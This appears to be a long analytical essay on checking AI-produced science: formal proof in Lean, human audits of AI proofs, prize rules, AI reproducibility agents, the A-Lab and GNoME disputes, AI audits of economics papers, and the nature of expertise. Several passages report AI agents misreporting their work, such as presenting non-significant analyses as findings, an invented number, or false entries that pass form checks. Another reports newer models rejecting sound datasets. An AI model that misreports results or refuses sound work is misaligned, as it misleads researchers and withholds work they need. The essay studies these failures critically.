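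Mismatches like these are to be expected, because the model revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, a faithful translation will fail, so the model has to find another way to prove the theorem. Rewriting the paper from the Lean code would not remove the problem, because someone would still have to check that the new text matches the code.

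If a theorem is so hard that the model could not have proved it without the paper's ideas, a successful formalisation is decent evidence that those ideas are mostly sound. Bastounis and colleagues' conclusion that formalisation may offer no confidence at all in the written argument is therefore too strong as a general rule. For the polynomial, formalisation is no evidence, because the model could easily prove the result unaided. This kind of evidence therefore gets weaker as models get better at proving theorems.

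### How far the undecidability result reaches

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook author who lists all polynomials p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with whole-number coefficients and picks one. The author defines N as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

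The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 gives a solution for every n, so no n qualifies and there is no N. Lean still accepts a natural-looking translation, because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation therefore has N = 0 and r = 1, and the identity compiles.

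A faithful translator would have to refuse this text, so it would have to determine for which polynomials N exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide this in every case. Their proof turns computer programs into polynomials so that N exists exactly when some input makes the program run forever. Deciding whether such an input exists is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always do even that. A machine given all the answers to the halting problem would still be unable to decide in every case whether N exists. More elaborate definitions of N can make the problem harder still, without limit.

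But this result is about the worst case. It shows that every translator fails on some texts, not how often translators fail on the texts that mathematicians write. Engineers prove every day that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs. The result also applies only to a translator that must always give a verdict. A translator that may answer "I can't tell" could require a proof that N exists before using it. It would never make this mistake, but it would turn away some meaningful texts.

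It is also unclear whether human readers do any better. Whether N exists is a fact about a polynomial, so asking the author what they meant doesn't settle it. No computer can decide every case, and nobody has shown that a mathematician can. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer an expert to a machine. The practical examples are a better reason, because they depend on whether two arguments are the same, and people can usually tell if they have the time. Even in those examples, a machine helped. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two Navier–Stokes passages, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes, and they confirmed the details by hand.

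### Correct answers to the wrong question

The fidelity gap does the most damage when it lies in the formal statement itself. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on this. A public website collects more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025 the researchers ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 that the site still listed as open. An AI verifier working in ordinary language picked out 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and graded the other 200.

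| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not what Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Aletheia didn't use a proof assistant here. If it had, and had interpreted the problems the same way, a perfect check would have rejected the 137 flawed answers and passed the other 63. About four in five of those 63 would have been valid proofs, but they would have answered questions Erdős had not meant to ask.

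Most of the misreadings arose because the agent had not received the website's definitions and some technical terms have several legitimate meanings. Other problems contained copying errors that made them too easy. In problem 75, the website had copied Erdős's sentence accurately, but Erdős had misstated the problem, which Feng and colleagues learned only by consulting outside experts. A translation can therefore be faithful to the text and still miss what the author wanted to know.

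For five of the 13 good answers, the agent had found a published solution. For three more, it had worked out a solution that turned out to exist already. The remaining five seemed new, two of them full solutions and three partial, but the researchers thought none would make a research paper by itself. They had earlier counted nine as new. They found that searching the literature took more effort than checking the mathematics, and formal verification doesn't help with that search.

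The models in this study are a year old, so the share of flawed answers is weak evidence about current systems. By September 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) was testing AI on 68 open Erdős problems and formally verifying every solution. It found that a current system could solve some problems of real mathematical interest. The organisers had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty, so much of the expert work came before the run.

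Even careful selection lets odd statements through at first. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with formal statements, considered including Vaught's conjecture. This says, roughly, that the number of countable structures satisfying a given set of axioms is either countable or as large as the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no size lies between those two, so anyone who assumes it can prove the conjecture in this form immediately, without learning anything about the structures. *OpenFrontiers* dropped the problem after a review identified this.

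At a larger scale such review can fail. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who examined the translations. Meta had said that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but one member could not find a formalised statement in it without a fatal error. Another found that the "formalised" part of a geometry book was already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models, which may well have made the same mistakes as the translator.

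### What human readers found in the August results

OpenAI's ten August results had certificates and were also checked by human reviewers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, collected 18 assessments of the ten chapters and examined what they established. Every chapter had at least one, and three had only one. No reviewer found an error in a main result that has held up under further checking. But some reviewers checked more thoroughly than others, and several accepted parts of a proof without rederiving them.

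The auditors withdrew one objection after looking at the typeset page. An early audit of Chapter 6, on quantum games that players repeat in parallel, had reported that a key condition was reversed. The condition contained the probability of failing a round, which the manuscript wrote as a W with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula referred to the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which may even have had a counterexample. An expert's objection also applies to a particular artefact, in this case a damaged copy of the formula, and that artefact can differ from what the author claimed.

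Chapter 8 proves a bound on the volume of certain convex bodies, known as Ehrhart's conjecture. One reviewer asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to average the two opinions and class the chapter as incompletely verified. That judgement concerns the written proof, but the main result also has a Lean certificate. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the result holds whether or not a reader can follow those steps.

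Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the formal theorem in Lean, the published theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement advertised in the announcement. Lean settles whether the formal theorem is proved. A reader who knows the field has to judge whether it means the same thing as the published theorem. The advertised achievement also depends on history and credit. In Chapter 5, for instance, the reviewers were confident in the proofs but thought the account of what was new should give more credit to established methods.

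The Navier–Stokes result shows why what is claimed for a proof needs checking separately from the proof itself. OpenAI proved that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth external force, can develop a singularity in finite time. This is statement C in the official description of the problem, and proving it counts as a solution. The result does not decide a separate statement in the description about fluids with no external force. Someone who reads only that Navier–Stokes has been solved will probably not realise this.

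One limit of the audit is that Sienicki and Sienicki are assessing a record that is partly their own, as they acknowledge, because they helped organise the reviews and took part in the mistaken Chapter 6 audit. Another is that the eighteen documents don't represent eighteen independent reviewers. Later mathematics provides better support, as another researcher has since proved a stronger version of the Chapter 7 theorem, on how hard it is to find the closest point in a lattice. If the definitions match, the stronger theorem implies the original.

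Human reading is much less reliable when there is no certificate. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose answers they knew but had not published. OpenAI submitted written proofs and at first thought one was likely correct, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that it changed its assessment after experts and others criticised the argument. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that First Proof also released its referee reports. These let outsiders see why an answer failed, which an expert's verdict alone would not show.

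### What the Clay Institute requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules are a well-known statement of what mathematicians want beyond a correct proof. Under the *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must gain general acceptance among mathematicians. As evidence of acceptance, the institute may consider articles, conferences and awards related to the work. If it decides to proceed, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area.

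The rules date from 2018 and do not mention formal proof, so a Lean certificate doesn't shorten the two-year wait or replace the referees. The institute can, however, relax its requirements for the publication if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. A proof published in a journal this month could not win before December 2028.

The rules serve purposes beyond checking correctness. The institute has to confirm that the solution answers the official question, and it pays special attention to whether the solution depends on earlier published insights. Lean does not help with the question of earlier insights, and the August results showed that this question can cause trouble. If the rules were only about correctness, they would now look slow. Two years of scrutiny would add very little to the case for the Riemann hypothesis, where independent checkers agree and people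 outside Anthropic wrote the statement.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has been cautious about Navier–Stokes. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), released three days after OpenAI published, said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the prize process "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, but this may not matter much, because the institute doesn't accept direct submissions and follows the literature itself.

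The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) says that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been found and formally verified, but that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The formal check took a day, and the institute has set no date for reaching that understanding. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the prize rules come from a pre-AI era, but the update keeps the principles behind them, which cover both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding.

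## What re-running, replication and measurement settle in the empirical sciences

Lean can check a proof because the proof contains everything that bears on whether the theorem follows. An empirical paper contains much less of what bears on its claim. The claim is about crystals, cells or tax returns, and researchers reach it through samples, instruments, data files and code, most of which the reader never sees. Scientists check different steps of this process in different ways, and a claim that passes one check can still fail another.

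| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the code | The reported numbers come from this code and these data | The code or the data |
| Independent re-implementation | The result does not depend on one program | The data, or a method both programs share |
| Held-out data | The pattern extends to unused cases from the same source | Its behaviour on cases from elsewhere |
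| Preregistration | The analyst chose the test before seeing the result | The choice of test |
| Blinded assessment | The scorer's expectations did not affect the scores | The scale, if it measures the wrong thing |
| Laboratory assay | The sample has the measured property | The inference from that property to the claim |
| Replication by another group | The effect appears again in new data | A bias that both groups share |

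### Re-running and rewriting the analysis

Re-running usually takes the least effort of these checks, and AI agents have reduced that effort further. Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 repeat published work from three fields on FABRIC, a shared network of research computers. The model cost about $34 in all, and they estimated that the work took between a sixth and a quarter of the usual effort. This is a rough figure because they estimated the usual effort from memory.

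The hardest case was a genomics study of how the bacterium *Caulobacter crescentus* copes with stress when it lacks certain proteins. The agent wrote 27 scripts and ran all ten stages of the analysis. Some intermediate results matched the paper exactly, including a table of 694,280 rows, and six of the paper's eight conclusions held. The seventh, about which strain ranked highest on one measure, came out differently, but the public data covered only four of the five strains. The eighth was only partly supported because it also depends on bench experiments, which code cannot repeat.

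The agent also made mistakes that did not stop any script from running. It ran some analyses on datasets cut down too far to give meaningful results, chose unsuitable statistical tests and misdescribed what groups of genes do. A biologist corrected these errors, and Thareja and colleagues think that several would otherwise have passed as valid results. The agent could calculate that a number differed from the published one by 15%, but it could not tell whether the cause was different hardware or a failed reproduction.

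A re-run can succeed while testing the wrong thing. One of the networking papers was about the second version of BBR, a method for controlling how fast computers send data. The agent's runs worked, and their output was filed under that version's name, but the machines were running software closer to the third version. Thareja and colleagues noticed and reported the mismatch. Anyone who re-ran the same files without reading their note would get matching numbers that falsely seemed to confirm a result about the second version.

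A failed re-run is harder to interpret than a successful one. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that SAI Labs had AI agents test 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the supporting material and repeated the experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 and more than 80% of the claims in eight.

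These figures are bad for machine learning, but they don't mean that most of the claims are false. An agent can fail because the claim is wrong, because the authors left out a file, because the experiment needs too much computing, or because the agent made a mistake. The last possibility is serious. In a 2025 comparison by the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues, teams led by AI reproduced only 37% of results and caught fewer errors than teams led by people. Models have improved a lot since then, but a reproduction rate still depends on the reproducer as well as the papers.

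Independent re-implementation goes further than re-running because another analyst writes a new program from the description of the method, so a bug in the original code should show up as a disagreement. Re-implementation also shows how much a result depends on choices that the description leaves open. In a project published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used different statistical models and adjusted for different variables, so their results could differ without any team making a mistake.

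The policy researcher Roger Pielke used Claude Code to redo the analysis in a 1999 paper he wrote with Chris Landsea, which found that hurricanes did more damage in the United States in La Niña years than in El Niño years. The new analysis used a newer temperature record, a slightly different threshold and revised damage figures. These changes reclassified a few borderline years, leaving 20 El Niño years between 1925 and 1997 instead of 22, but the finding held. Pielke then applied the method to the 28 hurricane seasons since 1997 and found the same relationship. The later seasons are more convincing evidence because nobody could have adjusted the 1999 analysis to fit them.

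### Keeping the answer from the analyst

Later hurricane seasons are natural held-out data, meaning data used to test a model but not to build it. A model can memorise the cases it was built on, and testing it on other cases exposes this. How much the test proves depends on how much those cases differ from the ones used to build the model.

*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that turns a dataset into a complete paper, and reports running it on 36 datasets. One dataset listed about 21,000 superconductors. When the agent held out whole chemical families, the model's prediction error was 3.1 to 7.0 times as large as when it held out materials at random. The random test was far too easy because a randomly chosen material usually has close relatives among those the model has already seen.

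The other dataset contained heart-sound recordings. The agent tried to predict which were abnormal from details of how they were made, without using the sound. Its predictions scored 0.60 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On recordings from a source it had not seen, the score fell to 0.35, worse than guessing. The recording details had predicted which collection a patient came from, and abnormal hearts were more common in some collections than in others. A model trained on the sounds could use the same shortcut and still do well on held-out recordings from the same clinics.

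Preregistration fixes the analysis plan in advance, so readers can see which test was supposed to count. An analyst who runs many tests has the same advantage as a producer who retries against a fallible check. With 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one will look significant 64% of the time. An agent can run 20 tests in minutes and write up only the one that worked.

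Li and colleagues tried to enforce some of this discipline in code. Their system stops an agent from finishing if a reported number is missing from the output of a real program run. An agent that reports two or more p-values has to state how many tests it ran and correct for all of them. Across the 36 runs, these and other checks sent work back 115 times. At least in this system, invented numbers were a much smaller problem than selective interpretation. Only one rejection was for a number that no program had produced. The largest group, 51 rejections in 26 of the runs, was for leaving a statistically non-significant analysis in the paper as if it were a finding.

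I would not want that result to oversell the checks.

Many of the checks test only whether the agent has filled in a form. Of the 28 rejections at the stage where the agent chooses its question, 25 were for blank fields, and an agent that enters a false statement in the data leakage field will pass. The rule on non-significant results usually moves them out of the manuscript and into the log of the run, where 67 of the 332 analyses ended up, so readers have to open the log to find them. The only graders were two AI models, which gave the papers an average of 6.3 out of 10, so nobody knows whether the checks made the papers more correct.

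In a 2025 study, Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah looked for four faults in AI scientist systems: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and picking the best result after the fact. Reviewers with the logs and code found such faults far more reliably than reviewers with only the finished paper. Without the log, a paper that reports the best of ten attempts can look identical to one that reports the only attempt. A journal that accepts AI-run studies should therefore ask for the complete log as well as the final code.

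Blinding hides the answer from whoever scores the outcome. Pielke describes a study in which Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI and human peer reviews. An AI judge preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs, which is weak evidence because AI judges tend to favour work like their own. Former journal editors, who did not know which review was which, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 pairs. Because the editors were blinded, their preference cannot be explained by a bias for or against AI as such. The reviews they preferred could still have been wrong about the papers, so King and Worthington also counted incorrect claims and found fewer in the AI reviews.

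### The A-Lab dispute

At the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, software chose recipes and robots mixed and heated powders. In 2023 the lab reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, or 71% of the 58 it had attempted. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) recounts how the announcement captivated scientists until chemists began publicly criticising the data.

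The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. The regularly spaced layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, so each compound produces its own pattern of peaks. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, software calculated the patterns of the intended compound and likely impurities, then adjusted them to fit the measured pattern as closely as possible. An attempt counted as a success if the fit implied that the intended compound made up more than half of the powder by weight.

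This criterion does not test whether a compound is new. The team had addressed novelty beforehand by choosing targets that calculations predicted to be stable and that were mostly absent from the reports it knew of. So the claim of 41 new compounds depended on both the fit and the earlier search being right.

Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data for all 43 products described in the paper and concluded in 2024 that none was a new material. Some of the automated fits were poor. The most common problem was disorder. Each element had its own position in the predicted crystal structures, but about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions.

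An invented example shows how software can miss this. Suppose a compound contains two similar metals in layers 4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If the metals alternate from layer to layer, the structure repeats every 8 ångströms. If they are mixed at random, every layer is the same on average, and the structure repeats every 4. Bragg's law relates the repeat distance d to the angle of the peak:

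λ = 2d · sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, and the beam turns by an angle of 2θ. For the usual copper X-rays, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, a distance of 4 ångströms gives a peak at about 22° and a distance of 8 ångströms one at about 11°. Both structures produce the peak at 22°, but only the ordered one produces the peak at 11°, which is weak when the two metals scatter X-rays similarly. A program that tries only the ordered structure can therefore match all the strong peaks and report a success. A crystallographer would look for the weak peak, find it missing, and suspect the disordered compound, which may have been in the databases for decades.

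Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could refine the patterns better than the software had, but argued that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* later published a correction in which, according to da Silva and colleagues, the A-Lab team revised the status of the original paper and acknowledged its limitations. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

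Ceder's defence is reasonable as far as the robots are concerned. They mixed and heated the powders without human help, and many of the powders probably contained compounds close to the intended ones. But the result became famous for the claim that the compounds were "novel", and no step in the automated pipeline could have supported that claim. A program could have used the critics' strongest point, which concerned disorder. Once a chemist has pointed out the problem, software can fit both the ordered and disordered structures and search the databases for them. Neutron diffraction can sometimes distinguish the two metals when X-rays can't.

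The same disagreement arose over the crystal predictions from Google DeepMind's GNoME system, which the company published alongside the A-Lab paper. GNoME proposed 2.2 million crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them as most stable. In 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, some ignored disorder, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to use. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made more than 700 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that the stability calculations often work, but it doesn't address Cheetham and Seshadri's complaint, which was mostly about whether the compounds would be useful.

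### Where a measurement is enough

An assay is most convincing when it measures exactly what is claimed. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool searched for better photocatalysts, which use light to drive a chemical reaction. The robot measured each mixture's activity, and the researchers made claims only about activity. Da Silva and colleagues contrast this project, whose results other scientists could reproduce, with the A-Lab. They attribute the difference to human oversight, but the Liverpool team's narrower claim probably mattered as much.

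OpenAI's protein designs of November 2026 are a similar case. The company's GPT-6 models designed proteins to attach to five chosen targets, and specialised biology models helped supply sequences and select candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs bound their targets. A binding assay brings the protein and its target together and measures whether they stay attached, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning or the design's plausibility to find out whether it binds.

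Even when results can be checked by measurement, a large number of attempts calls for some care. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 designs with an assay that gives a false positive for 1% of those that don't bind, and 110 designs appear to bind. About nine of the 110, or roughly one in twelve, would be false positives. Retesting the 110 with a different method would remove most of the false positives and take much less work than testing all 1,000 again.

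To be a useful drug, a protein that binds its target must also reach that target in the body, avoid affecting other proteins, change the course of a disease, and be safe at the dose required. Each of these needs its own measurements, and the last two need trials in patients. The assay shows that these proteins bind, but it would not support a headline about AI-designed medicines.

Replication by another group tests more of a study than re-running its analysis does, because new people collect new data with their own samples and instruments. The results often differ. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported on its repetitions of 100 psychology studies. 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did. A failed replication does not by itself show which study was wrong, since the second group may have used different participants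 or made its own mistakes.

Agreement between sources can also mislead if the sources are not independent. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict boiling points, and its predictions kept conflicting with a reference database more than 75 years old. Qazinform reports that Pios first assumed the model was wrong, then went back to the original literature and found errors in the database. Modern reference works had copied inaccurate measurements from century-old studies. A chemist who compared several handbooks would have found that they agreed and wrongly concluded that several laboratories had measured the same value.

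### What newer systems have changed

Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues described the AI scientist Kosmos in November 2025. Independent scientists assessed 102 statements from its reports and judged 79% of them accurate. The rate was 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for statements drawn from the literature, but only 58% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. An assessor can check the first two kinds by re-running the analysis or looking up the citation, but has no such procedure for an interpretation. The 58% figure rests on only about twenty statements, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low.

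Models have since become much better at the parts a procedure can check. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 203 life-science tasks, many with a deliberate flaw in the data or the method. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 36 out of 100 both for spotting unfit data and for carrying out sound analyses. GPT-6 Astra scored 86 on the first measure and 77 on the second.

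The remaining failures are often hard to see from the output. In one task the agent had to find the stretches of DNA that carry a particular chemical mark. By default, the software looks for narrow peaks, but this mark covers broad regions. With the default setting, the program runs without an error and returns a table that looks complete, but it splits each broad region into several fragments and understates the total marked area. Even when agents got full credit for recognising a flaw, in 30% of cases they got only half credit for reflecting it in their conclusions.

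Newer models have also become prone to rejecting good data. Huang and colleagues included sound datasets as controls, and the eight models accepted them in only 19 of 64 attempts. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, accepted one. Such agents catch many real faults, but someone who knows the field has to sort these from the false alarms.

An AI review can raise many issues even when most of the papers have no grave error. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an article from The Economist, reports that the company Refine reviewed 100 papers accepted by the five leading economics journals, using several AI models and a human check for serious errors. Refine raised 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The article also reports that an AI verifier checked 1,000 economics papers written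 by AI and found severe errors in 842. The two exercises used different methods, so they don't give a fair comparison of AI and human economists.

### Defects and contested choices

The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have shaped the case for taxing wealth with their estimates of inequality and tax avoidance. In October 2026 an anonymous auditor published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, a website that lists 2,035 problems in 138 papers. It rates 147 of these problems as serious enough to change a headline number, and 69% of the papers have at least one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately, recalculating its main numbers where they could. A third agent then tried to refute every problem they raised.

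The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in a blog post, called for "a radical revaluation" of the work and of the policy arguments based on it. The audit appeared six days before Californians voted on a wealth tax for billionaires, which they rejected. Zucman noted the timing and called the audit an "AI hit job". According to El Espectador's *Proposición 40*, he also replied that many of the supposed errors were methodological choices, and that other economists had debated the papers and later research had improved them. Jason Furman of Harvard used AI to examine the audit and found it biased.

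The audit's own figures support part of Zucman's reply. Pielke reports that the audit divides the 147 serious problems into 53 defects and 94 contested choices, so almost two-thirds of them are not errors in the ordinary sense. At most 53 of the 138 papers, or 38%, can contain a serious defect. The audit also reports that the direction of the main results generally holds, though their size often does not.

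A 2026 paper by Tippet and Zucman on a minimum tax for British households worth more than £100 million contains something close to a defect. Each household would top up its income tax until the total reached 2% of its wealth. Tippet and Zucman assume that all these households now pay income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth, but according to the audit, the study they cite uses 1.2% for those worth less than £1 billion. Using the higher figure would reduce the new tax on a household with £200 million from £3.6 million to £1.6 million, and total revenue from about £10 billion to £8 billion. Anyone can check the auditor's reading against the cited study.

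Saez and Zucman attribute all of the corporate tax to shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear a share. On the first assumption, the tax rate of the richest 1% of Americans has fallen by 13 percentage points since 1950. On the agencies' assumption, the fall is 8 to 10 points, according to the audit. Re-running the files will reproduce either result, but it can't show which assumption is right, and economists have good arguments on both sides. It is sensible to report both figures, because calling the higher one an error treats the agencies' convention as a fact.

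The audit's most damaging finding is that 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction exaggerate the paper's claim. Careless mistakes should fall more evenly in both directions, so Saez and Zucman may tend to make choices that favour their conclusions. But the third agent graded each problem by how much it undermined the paper's headline claim, so a mistake that understated the claim would be unlikely to count as major or moderate. To separate the two explanations, the auditor would need to run the same procedure on work by economists who reach the opposite conclusions.

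Specific, checkable objections deserve an answer whether a person or an AI produced them. Some of the 53 defects may well require corrections, but it is currently hard to tell which. Pielke, who welcomes AI replication and expects much more of it, points out that the auditor claims to have re-run the papers but released neither code nor data, so other researchers cannot re-run the audit.

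## What domain expertise is and when it can be trusted

An expert in public economics should decide which of the 53 alleged defects in Saez and Zucman's papers need correcting. But a person can be called an expert without being one.

A domain expert's trained judgement tracks what is true in a field, so the expert's answers must change when the facts do. Suppose 90% of the manuscripts that reach a journal are sound. A referee who approves every manuscript is right 90% of the time but has shown no expertise. A better referee approves 95% of the sound manuscripts and 40% of the unsound ones. That referee is right only slightly more often, 91.5% of the time, but a manuscript they reject has a 57% chance of being unsound, compared with 10% for all manuscripts.

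People usually judge expertise by credentials, seniority or fluency, because these are easy to see. A credential shows that someone once passed a test, possibly on questions other than the one at hand. Seniority shows how long someone has worked. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 measurements of how doctors' knowledge and quality of care varied with their years in practice, and found that in 32 of them the longer-serving doctors did worse on every outcome. Fluency is an even poorer guide. In the early 1970s, researchers hired an actor to lecture as "Dr Myron L. Fox" on game theory in medical education. The lecture was full of contradictions and invented words, but the psychiatrists, psychologists and educators who heard it mostly rated it favourably. Language models write fluently about every field, so fluency is now a less reliable sign than ever that someone can judge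 a result.

Researchers who write about using AI mostly agree that domain expertise matters. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 articles and found that the skill mentioned most often was knowing the subject well enough to check the output. This is evidence of what researchers believe, not of how well experts check it.

### Doing the work and talking about it

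The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as building a detector or proving a theorem. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss the work as practitioners do without being able to do it. People acquire it by spending a long time with practitioners. Collins, for example, began talking to gravitational-wave physicists in the 1970s.

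In 2006 Collins, who is not a physicist, took part in a version of Turing's imitation game. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them separately. One question was whether a laser interferometer could detect a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. An ordinary gravitational wave squashes such a ring into an oval. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven couldn't tell, and two chose Collins.

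So someone who has never built a detector can learn to talk about detectors well enough to convince specialists. This is encouraging for editors and funders, who constantly have to judge work they could not do. But the test was small, with one unusually well-prepared candidate, and measured only written answers. A current language model has read far more physics than Collins and would probably do well on the test, which is a reason to give it less weight when the candidate is a machine.

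Some of what contributory experts know never appears in their answers. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote that we know more than we can tell. In his example, a cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

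Collins found the same thing in laboratories. In the early 1970s several British groups were trying to build a TEA laser, a new design using carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. Detailed descriptions were in print, but no group got a laser working from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built one, and contact with someone who only knew about the lasers was not enough. The leads from the capacitor to the electrodes had to be short, for example, but some builders had kept them short without realising that this was why their lasers worked, so they could not have put it in a paper.

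Once somebody had identified the problem with the leads, the fix became an instruction that anyone could follow. Tacit knowledge can therefore shrink as people write it down, though nobody can say in advance how much remains. An AI system that learned a field from its publications will lack whatever they leave out, and so will any of its users who learned the field the same way.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

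Experts often judge quickly and can't fully explain how. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposite views of such judgements and tried to settle their differences in a joint 2009 paper. Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to give way and got their crews out. Kahneman had spent decades documenting confident judgements that turned out wrong. They agreed that intuition is reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the cues an expert can see are linked to particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

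People can feel just as sure in an irregular environment, so confidence is not one of the conditions. A person can also meet the conditions for one task but not another. Kahneman and Klein contrasted anaesthetists, who see within minutes how a patient responds, with radiologists, who often never learn whether a diagnosis was right.

Some research tasks give quick feedback and others give it slowly. A synthetic chemist usually finds out within a day or two whether a reaction worked, and a mathematician who thinks a lemma is false can look for a counterexample that afternoon. Someone who predicts which research programme will matter in ten years finds out whether they were right perhaps three or four times in a career.

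Where feedback is poor, simple rules often beat experts. In 1954 Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical formulas, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. Robyn Dawes later showed that a formula usually beats the expert even if it gives every predictor the same weight. In one of his examples, a couple's rate of lovemaking minus their rate of quarrelling predicted how happy they said they were.

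Later meta-analyses supported Meehl. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues compared formulas with expert judgement across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were clearly better in 63, the experts were better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues reported that predictions about job candidates had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance when assessors combined the information in their heads, and 0.44 when a formula combined the same sort of information. Formulas probably do better because, unlike a tired assessor, they always give the same answer to the same case.

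This is strong evidence against letting experts combine evidence in their heads, but they are still useful for other work. People who knew the subject chose the predictors in those formulas, and Dawes thought that people were good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. Meehl also described a case where a person should overrule the formula, in which it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight but the professor broke a leg this morning. However, experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions and usually end up less accurate than the formula alone.

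Nearly all of these studies also concern recurring outcomes, so researchers can fit a formula to hundreds of past cases. A new theorem or an unfamiliar mechanism in a cell has no comparable set of cases.

### How often referees agree

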